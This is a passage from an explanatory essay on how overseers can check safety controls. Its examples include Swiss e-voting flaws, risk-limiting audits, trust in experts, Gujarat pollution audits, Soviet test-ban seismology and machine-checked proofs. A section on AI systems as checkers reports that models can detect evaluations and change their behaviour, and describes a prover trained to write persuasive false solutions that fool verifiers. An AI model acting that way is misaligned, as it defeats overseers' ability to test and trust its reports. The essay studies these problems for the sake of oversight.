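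In the Swiss code, each server made its own public values by raising a known number to random powers. Knowing those exponents would let a server cheat, so security depended on the software erasing them from memory. Lewis and colleagues described two ways to alter votes using the exponents. One worked on votes for which the attacker had obtained secret random numbers from the voters' computers. The other let the last server alter votes without those numbers if the election used certain settings. No change to the auditors' procedure could have exposed the manipulation. The remedy was to generate the public values by a method that leaves nobody knowing the exponents, and to have every verifier check that the servers followed it.

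A non-specialist could not have found this flaw. The false proof passed the official test, and the faulty lines of code did produce properly random values. Scytl also had a formal security proof, and Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think it contained an error. But that proof assumed that the shuffle was sound, and a program that checks each step of a proof does not reveal whether the proof's assumptions hold in the real system. Three sets of specialists found the flaw independently: Lewis and colleagues, Thomas Haines in Norway, and Rolf Haenni in Bern.

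Haines and colleagues then found a fault in the check that voters themselves perform. A malicious program on a voter's computer could submit a meaningless vote with a false proof that it was valid, and the servers would still return the codes on the voter's sheet. The voter would be satisfied that the codes matched, but the vote would be invalid after decryption. Voters could compare the codes without expert knowledge, but only a cryptographer could have told them whether a match showed that their vote was valid.

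This exposes the gap in the safety argument, since performing a check yourself helps little if you have to trust others about what it proves. But the episode also shows that publishing code can do a lot for safety. A Swiss ordinance required the operator to publish the source code and allowed anyone to study and write about it, and Haines and colleagues credit that rule with bringing the problems to light. They found that one of the weaknesses was also in an earlier version, which several cantons had already used in binding votes, and that another affected a system used in New South Wales. The German court was still right that publication does not let ordinary citizens check an election. Published code lets many specialists check one another, which is good for q but does little to meet the legitimacy argument.

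### Internet voting in Switzerland now

Switzerland withdrew the system from the vote of May 2019 and redesigned its trials. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Media releases* describe the stricter security requirements and independent examinations that followed, and the March 2023 decision to let three cantons resume trials with a limited part of the electorate.

On 8 March 2026, the canton of Basel-Stadt could not open its electronic ballot box. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reports that officials had three USB sticks with the correct code, but none of them worked, and 2,048 votes went uncounted. Most people eligible to vote online there were Swiss citizens living abroad. The canton traced the error to its own access to the system, and the Chancellery said the encrypted votes were unaffected. Unlike the flaw of 2019, this failure was obvious to everybody, but noticing it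 did not help the voters because there were no paper ballots to count instead.

Basel-Stadt suspended its trials, while other cantons reviewed their procedures and carried on. Five took part in the vote of 29 November 2026, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026). In Neuchâtel, which was offering online voting for the first time since 2019, 9,755 of the 19,115 people registered for it voted online, a turnout of 51%. Turnout across the canton was 42%, though people who register are probably keener voters. Graubünden plans to extend access to about 66% of its electorate in February 2027. Geneva's parliament voted 78 to 8 to resume trials, aiming to start in June 2027, according to Inside IT's *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026). Swiss Post announced in August 2026 that its latest test had found no critical flaws and one high-risk issue, according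 to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026).

The Swiss have in effect accepted checking by specialists in return for easier access, at least for part of the electorate. The German court made a similar allowance for postal voting, but postal votes are still paper ballots that anyone can count.

### Let the machine count and check the paper

A voting system can use complicated software that nobody has to trust. Rivest and Wack (2006) called a system *software independent* if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Systems that scan paper ballots meet this definition because people can recount the ballots, but the Nedap machines did not meet it.

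The idea starts from pessimism about inspecting software. Appel and Stark (2020) expect between 100 and 1,000 bugs in every million lines of code, and say that at any given time a voting machine probably contains at least one exploitable weakness. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, accepts that a particular machine's software may be perfectly correct, but says it is difficult to convince anybody of this. He advises people to "verify the election results, not the voting system". Under his test, a voting system depends on its software if an adversary who secretly replaced all of it could then steal the election without fear of detection.

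Rivest calls a system *strongly* software independent if officials can also correct a detected error without holding the election again. Scanned paper ballots allow this. Detection alone can leave an overseer knowing that the system failed but without a result, much as happened in Basel-Stadt when votes could not be read. Rivest also counts many cryptographic systems as software independent, so the definition does not guarantee that a layperson can do the checking.

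Someone still has to examine the paper records. Rivest and Virza's *Software Independence Revisited* adopts a formula from Philip Stark and David Wagner, "evidence = auditability + auditing". Auditors have to confirm that the records are complete and that nobody has tampered with them. They also have to compare the records with the announced result, which often doesn't require a full hand count.

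A *risk-limiting audit* checks a random sample of the paper ballots. Officials choose a risk limit, the highest acceptable chance that the audit will confirm a wrong outcome. They keep sampling until the evidence is strong enough to meet that limit, or they count every ballot by hand.

Suppose a scanner reports that Ana beat Ben by 10% of all ballots cast, and the risk limit is 5%. The officials first lock the scanner's reading of each numbered ballot, so that nobody can change it later, and then draw ballots at random. If Ana did not win, the scanner's mistakes must have created a lead of at least 10%. Each misread ballot can add at most two votes to her lead, by taking one from Ben and giving it to her, so the scanner must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. The chance that one random draw misses all of these is at most 0.95, and the chance that 59 draws do is at most 0.95⁵⁹, which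 is below the 5% limit. The officials can therefore stop if all 59 ballots match the scanner's readings.

The number of ballots an audit needs to check hardly depends on whether ten thousand or ten million were cast, but it depends a lot on the margin. With a lead of 1%, the audit needs 598 matching ballots.

When scanners keep no record that officials can match to a particular paper ballot, auditors can keep a running score instead. For the 10% lead, they start at 1, multiply by 1.1 for each vote drawn for Ana and by 0.9 for each vote drawn for Ben, and stop if the score reaches 20. If Ana really won by the reported margin, this typically takes around 600 ballots. With a 1% lead and the multipliers adjusted to match, it takes about 60,000, and a full hand count may be simpler.

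Observers need no training to watch somebody roll dice for the random numbers, see the right sheets come out of the box and read the crosses. They can keep the running score on a pocket calculator. They need a statistician to explain that 20 is the right place to stop because, if Ana had tied or lost, the score would have at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching it. The comparison of 59 ballots is easier, and a secondary-school pupil could follow the reasoning as long as every ballot matches. If one doesn't, someone has to calculate how many more ballots to draw. Elections that share out seats in proportion to votes also need specialist work at the start, because a few votes can move a seat and the relevant margin is harder to find.

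In most elections, the audit makes a full count unnecessary. Because the ballots are on paper, a full count is still possible in every election, and voters who do not trust the statistician can ask for one if the law gives them that right.

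## Relying on specialists to do the checking

Nobody can watch a software filter stop a cleverly disguised message the way voters can watch an audit of paper ballots, so most overseers have to ask a specialist whether such a control works. The German court would not let experts certify an election on the citizens' behalf. For a filter or a factory chimney, however, only the safety argument applies, so a specialist's word is enough if it is good evidence that the control works.

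### Why overseers should often defer

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson who has not done the research, and could not do it or follow it, may have good reason to think that somebody else has done it properly. He adds that people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested".

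Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent a combined 50 or so working years collecting the data, and five groups then searched millions of photographs to find 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. An inspector who took a course in network security would therefore still rely on specialists, though on different ones.

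Refusing to defer to a specialist can increase risk. If a specialist's report could justify the inspector in sharing the designers' 97% confidence in the filter, an inspector who still chose the air gap would accept more than two and a half times the filter's risk.

Hardwig allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly. When experts disagree, Hardwig thinks the layperson should suspend judgment or admit to deciding on some non-rational basis.

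Many safety controls fall under the exceptions. The operator often hires the specialist, and an inspector who must approve one of two rooms cannot suspend judgment. Hardwig also says that even a second-rate expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. That is true if the expert is honest, but not if the operator has paid the expert to give a particular answer.

### Choosing between specialists

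Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials and ratings they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

A novice who cannot judge two experts' premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs, since a well-coached witness has both.

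The number of specialists who agree is less informative than it looks. Suppose the inspector is 80% confident in the filter and consults a specialist who approves nine in ten sound filters and three in ten unsound ones. Approval is three times as likely if the filter is sound, so it raises the odds from 4:1 to 12:1, and q to 0.92. If a second specialist with the same record tests the filter separately and also approves it, q rises to 0.97. But if the second specialist just repeats the first one's decision, q stays at 0.92. Goldman proves more generally that a second opinion adds nothing if the second expert is as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, even if the second follows only 40% of the time. But an expert who starts from a colleague's reasons and tries hard to refute them does add evidence by agreeing in the end.

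Specialists' agreement can be as weak as evidence when the same operator pays them all as when they copy one another. If specialists who want the operator's business approve 95% of sound filters and 90% of unsound ones, two separate approvals raise q only from 0.80 to about 0.82, which is still not quite enough to make the filter a better choice than the air gap. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

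Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust a specialist. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anybody in the right town on the day can see whether the prediction was correct. Similarly, a car owner can tell that a mechanic's repair worked without understanding it.

All five kinds of evidence get weaker in conditions that are common in safety work:

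| Evidence | Few experts | One paymaster | One shared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Perhaps nobody to argue the other side | Nobody gains by raising an awkward point | Nobody questions the common assumption |
| Agreement | Often teacher and pupil, or close colleagues | May reflect what the client wants | Includes agreement on the method's errors |
| Credentials | Examiners and candidates know each other | Show competence, not honesty | Certify skill in a method that may be faulty |
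| Interests | Hard to find anybody without a stake | Easy to see, but the same on both sides | A bias across the whole field is hard for outsiders to detect |
| Track record | Few cases to judge by | Useful if the client cannot hide the outcome | Can expose the error once the true answer is known |

Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can reliably reach better-justified judgments this way.

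Track records are the most reliable evidence in the table, but safety controls often produce very little of it, so an overseer who wants a track record may have to create one. If a control guards against an accident that would otherwise happen once in 50 years, an overseer can learn almost nothing from ten accident-free years about whether the control works or whether the specialist who approved it is reliable.

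### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to hire outside auditors. The auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. They could lose their licence for a false report, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

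Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. A random draw moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, less than a full set of measurements usually cost.
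3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a *back-check* but not where it would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. About 56% of these readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85% as compliant, so they had wrongly reported compliance in 29% of all readings. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit.

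The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, a report of compliance was correct about 66% of the time under the old system and 92% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement.

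Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Part of the gap comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

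Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so they could not separate the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, because back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency, and higher pay alone would not stop bribes.

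An official who knows no chemistry could run most of this system, since it requires drawing lots, paying invoices and comparing two columns of numbers. The official might have become suspicious earlier, because the audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include. The cluster of readings just under the limit was another clue, but honest auditors would have reported the same pattern if plants had aimed for the cheapest legal level, and the back-checks were needed to rule that out.

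The official still has to trust the colleges, but needs much less from them than from the auditors. The colleges visited only a sample of plants, and the rules barred them from auditing plants of this class, so they had no clients among the plants to please. Back-checks could not have revealed a fault in the measuring technique, because the colleges used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, and both sets of readings would have contained the same error.

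### Measuring Soviet nuclear tests

An error of that kind led to a long dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side planned to measure the other's explosions mainly from the seismic waves they produced.

van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain the method. Analysts measured the waves at many stations, averaged the results into a magnitude M, and worked out the yield Y in kilotons from

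M = a + b · log Y + c

The constants a and b came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The correction c allowed for the rock beneath a different test site. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of it through. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan, and an analyst who leaves out c will overestimate the bomb's yield. American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

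When both countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported several Soviet tests well above it. The following year the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. Suppose the geology made bombs look twice as large as they were. Because seismic magnitudes are logarithmic, correcting for half of the difference in magnitude would make a legal 150-kiloton test look, on average, like one of about 212 kilotons.

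From 1981 to 1990, US administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and seismologists objected. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed the accusations on a failure to account properly for differences between the test sites. According to van der Vink and Paine, a series of reviews found no technical basis for the charge. With the best estimate of c, a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but no more than random scatter would explain.

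*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, took the opposite view. It accused the Carter administration of adopting the correction to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, so that tests that had appeared to be 300 kilotons became legal. A senator with no training in geology might well have found this convincing, since a government had changed its formula and the violations had disappeared, but the same senator could also understand that the Alaskan test took place nine years before anybody signed the treaty. That test is the sort of track record Goldman has in mind, a case where the experts' formula gave an answer that turned out to be wrong.

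The other kinds of evidence were less helpful. Each side had answers to the other's arguments, and each had an interest in the outcome. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits on testing. Among their critics, van der Vink had directed a study of the subject for Congress, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The two openly argue for one side in their article.

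Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty to Congress. Scientists called the method accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses presented this as room for cheating up to 300 kilotons. But a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more. A country that cheated could not count on a low measurement, especially over several tests. A wrong value of c, however, shifts every estimate in the same direction, so averaging over even a hundred tests doesn't remove the error.

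The remedy was to measure the waves from Soviet explosions of known size. The treaty called for an exchange of such data after ratification, but the Senate did not ratify it, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The exchange did not happen until June 1988.

President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable indicated the yield. Officials called this a direct measurement, though it too depended on the surrounding rock. In 1988 the two countries tried their methods together on one explosion in each country. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave a yield between 155 and 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismic stations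 had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit. American officials insisted that the test had been below the limit.

They were probably right, since the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX was a factor of 1.3. The explosion showed that a reading above 150 was not proof of cheating, even with the method the administration preferred, though one explosion could not show which method was better. Outsiders could not run the same comparison for the Soviet test, because the US government withheld that test's yield even though the Soviet Union had agreed to its publication. In 1989 a Soviet journal listed the yields of earlier tests. Four of them matched seismic readings from Norway to within 30%, but that is a small sample, and the yields were the Soviet side's own figures. The administration softened its accusation in 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

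Better seismology could have settled only part of the dispute. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the study that van der Vink directed, notes that how much verification is enough depends on how valuable people think a treaty is and how much risk they will accept. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted accuracy within a factor of two because they thought one undetected violation would gain the Soviet Union little. But whether Soviet tests had exceeded 150 kilotons was a factual question. The senators could not have worked out c, but they could have insisted on a few explosions of known size and compared the predictions with the results.

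### AI systems as specialist checkers

AI systems could relieve the shortage of specialists. A human engineer might sample a few hundred lines of a filter's code and a week of its logs, while an AI system can read all the code and logs and answer the inspector's questions in plain language. A small regulator could then examine controls it would otherwise have to take on trust. But the inspector now relies on the AI system and has to judge whether to trust it, as Goldman's novice has to judge whether to trust an expert.

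Outsiders can sometimes establish an AI system's track record without seeing inside it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a statistical program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but researchers compared its predictions with those of untrained volunteers and found it only marginally more accurate.

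Rost argues that more capable systems are harder to check, because recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. A statistician could assess COMPAS if its formula were published, but Rost thinks even full access to a frontier model's internals and training records would not solve this problem. The paper relies on one author's ratings of six governance arrangements, and Rost concedes that it cannot separate the effects of more capable AI from those of weaker institutions.

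An AI checker that can detect tests would undermine the remedy that worked in Gujarat. Back-checks kept auditors honest because the auditors could not tell which readings the colleges would repeat. An inspector can do something similar by hiding known faults in the code that an AI checker reviews. But if the checker can tell planted faults from real ones, its score measures only how it behaves in tests. The inspector would do better to use faults that other people have found in real systems but not yet published, and to record any faults that come to light after the checker has approved a control.

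Extra AI reviewers may add little. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions are close to Goldman's example of a guru with devoted followers. The overseer should also choose the model and write its instructions, because an operator who can try several models and submit the most favourable report is shopping for an auditor, as the Gujarat plants did.

An AI checker can also give reasons that a person can follow, but training it to do so may reduce its accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger model, the prover, learned in some rounds to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in others to write wrong ones that would fool it. As training went on, people working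 under time pressure became better at judging the prover's honest solutions. But a model trained only to get the right answer solved more of the problems. Leading models now solve such problems easily, so the accuracy lost in this study is a poor guide to how much would be lost on harder work.

Giving up some accuracy for clearer reasoning can still be worthwhile. Suppose one AI checker misjudges 5% of controls, and its reasoning is so dense that the inspector catches only a fifth of the mistakes. Another misjudges 10%, but writes so clearly that the inspector catches four fifths. The second checker leaves 2% of controls with an undetected mistake, compared with 4% for the first. This advantage disappears if the inspector is too busy to read the reasons, or if the checker has learned to make wrong reasons persuasive. Kirchner and colleagues trained their prover to write persuasive false solutions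 in the deceptive rounds, and people became worse at spotting them.

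## Machine-checked proofs and what a non-specialist can check in them

An AI checker that has learned to write persuasive reasons can mislead an inspector. Persuasive writing has no effect on a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The inspector of the filtered room could ask for a machine-checked proof about the filter, run the proof checker and ignore the operator's explanations, but would still have to work out what the proof was about.

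### A proof about a very small program

Suppose the room may send out at most 100 gigabytes of data a day, and a small program called the gate enforces the limit.

1. At midnight, the gate sets a running total, T, to 0.
2. When somebody asks to send a file of x gigabytes, the gate calculates T + x.
3. If T + x is 100 or less, the gate sends the file and changes T to T + x. Otherwise it refuses and leaves T alone.

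The proof has to cover every possible sequence of requests. Somebody first writes the specification:

T ≤ 100 after every request, whatever the requests are.

At midnight T is 0, which is within the limit. Suppose T is within the limit just before some request. If the gate refuses the request, T stays the same. If the gate accepts it, the new total is T + x, which the gate has already checked is 100 or less. So no request can push T over the limit.

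Before a proof checker can check this argument, a person or an AI system has to write it in a formal language and name the rule that justifies each step. One common rule is that "B" follows from "A" and "if A, then B". The checker compares every step with its list of rules, and it would reject a proof that left out the case where the gate refuses.

This specification is weaker than it looks, because a gate that refuses every file satisfies it. It would also have to require the gate to send any file for which T + x is 100 or less. Even then, T is only a number in a computer's memory, and it matches the amount of data leaving the room only if x is the file's true size and nothing else can use the cable.

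### Hard to find, easy to check

Finding the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,633 takes a while, but anybody can check that 89 × 97 is right. Proofs, too, are often harder to find than to check. In a proof about a program, the difficult part may be finding a statement that stays true at every step and is strong enough to imply what the overseer wants, but the checker doesn't have to search for anything.

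Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is an excellent job for AI models because the checker rejects any nonsense and the model tries again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports an extreme case. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote a version for Lean, a widely used language and checker for proofs. It had 13 million lines and included 29,500 intermediate theorems.

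The software that helps people and AI systems build proofs is large and has bugs. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes two ways to avoid relying on all of it. A system meets the first, the *de Bruijn criterion*, if it can hand over the complete proof for a small independent program to check. Someone who completely distrusts the supplier can write that program themselves, and then needs to trust only it and the rules of logic. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues) describes a minimal system for proofs about machine code, in which a user had to trust fewer than 2,700 lines.

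Other systems save memory by discarding the proof steps and keeping only the finished theorems. Only a protected core of the program, the *kernel*, can create a theorem. Paulson regards this as a sound alternative to storing proofs, but a sceptic has to trust the kernel because there is no stored proof to recheck.

The de Bruijn criterion changes which specialists an overseer has to trust. A parliament without programmers could ask three universities to each write a checker, and none of them would need to understand the filter or deal with its operator.

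### What still has to be right

The gate's proof assumes that T is a whole number that can grow without limit. Suppose the chip stores T + x in one byte, which holds numbers up to 255 and then starts again from 0. If T is 90 and somebody asks to send 170 gigabytes, the sum should be 260, but the chip gets 4. The gate sends the file, and 260 gigabytes have left the room even though every step of the proof is correct.

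| What has to be right | How it can go wrong | What a layperson can judge |
|---|---|---|
| The specification matches what people want | A gate that refuses everything passes | Whether a plain-language version is what they want; a specialist has to confirm the translation |
| The model of the machine and its surroundings | The chip's numbers start again from 0 | Very little, though they can ask for a list of the assumptions |
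| The checker | A bug lets a false claim through | Whether it rejects a few false proofs, but not whether it rejects them all |
| The running program is the one in the proof | The operator installs another version | Whether two short fingerprints of the program match, if they trust the device that calculates them |

The fingerprint comparison fails if the suspect machine calculates its own fingerprint, as the German voting computers did.

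A proof also covers only some of an inspector's doubts. An inspector who is 95% sure of each of the four claims about a control is about 81% sure that all four hold. A proof that made the design claim certain would raise that to about 86%. In the example of the two rooms, this is just enough to make the filter a better choice than the air gap, but no proof of the design could raise the inspector's confidence further, because the other three claims would still be in doubt.

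### Reading the theorem

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagined somebody announcing a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 29 years before Anthropic announced one. He separated two questions that a sceptic should ask. The first is whether the file is a valid proof in the stated logic, which a machine can check. The second is whether the statement it proves is really Fermat's Last Theorem. Only a person can answer that, because it requires comparing the formal statement with an idea in people's heads.

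Pollack's list of what the reader needs to check is much shorter than the 13 million lines. It contains the final statement, any assumptions, and every definition that the statement uses, together with the definitions those rely on. For Fermat's theorem, the definitions concern whole numbers, addition and powers, and a secondary-school pupil could follow them given some help with the notation.

Safety claims usually need many more definitions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company used Claude to formalise the main theorems from 30 pages of new cryptography that nobody had yet peer-reviewed. People had to audit the definitions, and this was the main bottleneck.

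Assumptions can also be easy to miss. In Lean, an author can declare an *axiom*, which the checker accepts without proof. When the Ethereum Foundation reviewed a published verification of a cryptographic system, it went through the files and listed the assumptions separately from the proved results. The system's developers had also listed several unproved assumptions, including one about the consistency of memory.

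People read symbols on a screen, while the checker works on a data structure in memory. If the software that converts one into the other is misleading, a valid proof may not mean what it appears to mean. Suppose a contractor redefines "≤" so that "T ≤ 100" is true of every number. The screen would show the right specification, but the checker would accept a proof for a gate with no limit. Freek Wiedijk's *Pollack-Inconsistency* (2012) proposes a simple test of whether a proof system can read back a formula it has printed and recover the same formula, and shows that many leading systems failed it.

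Paulson imagines a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides this by tampering with how formulas are displayed. He thinks building proof software to withstand such tricks "smacks of paranoia". His view is reasonable among mathematicians, but a treaty inspector has to plan for an operator who cheats.

One remedy is for the overseer to write the theorem and the operator to supply only the proof. A Lean tool called comparator then checks that the proof establishes the overseer's theorem. According to its instructions, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, the result can be trusted only if the operator controls nothing except the proof file. The overseer must not have compiled that file beforehand, because compiling it could let the file alter the theorem. The software that isolates the file must also work, and the Lean kernel must be correct. The overseer also needs somebody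 who can write the theorem in Lean.

### Where verified systems fail

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and has to keep them consistent when a server crashes or a message goes missing. The researchers read the code, tested the systems with repeated and reordered messages and disk errors, and checked whether bugs from one system also appeared in the others. The search took more than eight months and included a specific check for mistakes in the protocols, the rules the servers follow to stay consistent.

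They found 16 bugs, and none of them was in the protocols.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A user of Verdi could hide a second command inside another |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the server to act only once on a repeated request |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could approve any program, even one that asserted a falsehood |

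The build tool did this whenever the prover, the program that searches for proofs, crashed. The copy that came with IronFleet did crash, because IronFleet's developers had packaged it with incompatible files. To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, the researchers changed seven lines of the program to switch off its protection against repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification.

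IronFleet's developers did not accept that the gap was a bug, because they understood *linearizability*, the property they had set out to prove, as not covering repeated requests. Specialists can evidently disagree about what a specification should contain, so an overseer should ask for examples of what it allows and what it forbids.

Bugs of this kind clustered in a few hundred lines where the proved parts met the rest of the system, and the researchers' testing toolkit could detect 13 of the 16. The researchers also looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs and found 12 protocol bugs. Those systems are larger and have far more users, so the researchers warn against comparing totals. Three research prototypes are also a small sample. Still, the proofs seem to have prevented the errors they covered.

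Xuejun Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2011 when they tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a chip. They generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. Fonseca and colleagues report that they tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's behaviour. Some arose because CompCert's model of one chip left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. But CompCert's latest development version was the only compiler they tested that they could not get to translate a program wrongly, even after about six years of processor time.

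Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). seL4, the verified core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of program, or about half a working day per line of program, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

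Recent faults have mostly been in the same places. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the library's developer, reports that a formally verified cryptographic library produced wrong outputs because of a bug in an internal component. The official notice attributed the bug to that component rather than to the library, but Symbolic Software points out that this made no difference to the people who got the wrong results. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writes as a developer of verified libraries and accepts that suppliers must state precisely what they have proved and what they take on trust. Testers ran a compression program with a Lean proof 105 million times and found no memory error in the program itself. They did find a way to make it fail that the specification had not ruled out, and a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

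Proof checkers can have bugs. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), bugs that let a checker accept a false claim are rare and tend to occur in cases the developer never thought to test. Its remedy is a second, independently written Lean checker. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, now runs competing checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. In a discussion thread about the site, which Breitner (2026) opened in January, a user pointed to a case where Nanoda, an independent checker, wrongly let an author label something as a theorem when it was not a statement that could be true or false. This error does not by itself mean that anyone could use Nanoda to prove a falsehood.

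A mathematician is unlikely to find a flaw in a proof checker by accident, but an AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof is more likely to find one, whether or not anybody intended it to. Running the proof through a second checker helps, unless both checkers have the same flaw.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

AI has made proofs much easier to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). All the libraries were already in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs *fuzz tests*, feeding programs large numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes.

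The team turned each fuzz test into a specification requiring that no input under 64 megabytes cause a crash. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the Rocq proof system checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs covered 239 entry points, the places where a test starts running a library's code, and that the work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

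A layperson can understand this specification, which requires the program to finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They can also see that it doesn't require correct output, so a library that decodes a medical image wrongly but doesn't crash would pass.

The conditions are harder to judge. The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, have all their code in one file and run within a fixed amount of memory. They rely on mathematical models of Linux and of RISC-V, a chip design that most phones and laptops do not use. If a phone maker compiled the same library for a different chip, the proof would not cover the resulting program. The proofs also do not cover other entry points or faulty hardware. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proofs protect only people who install the fix.

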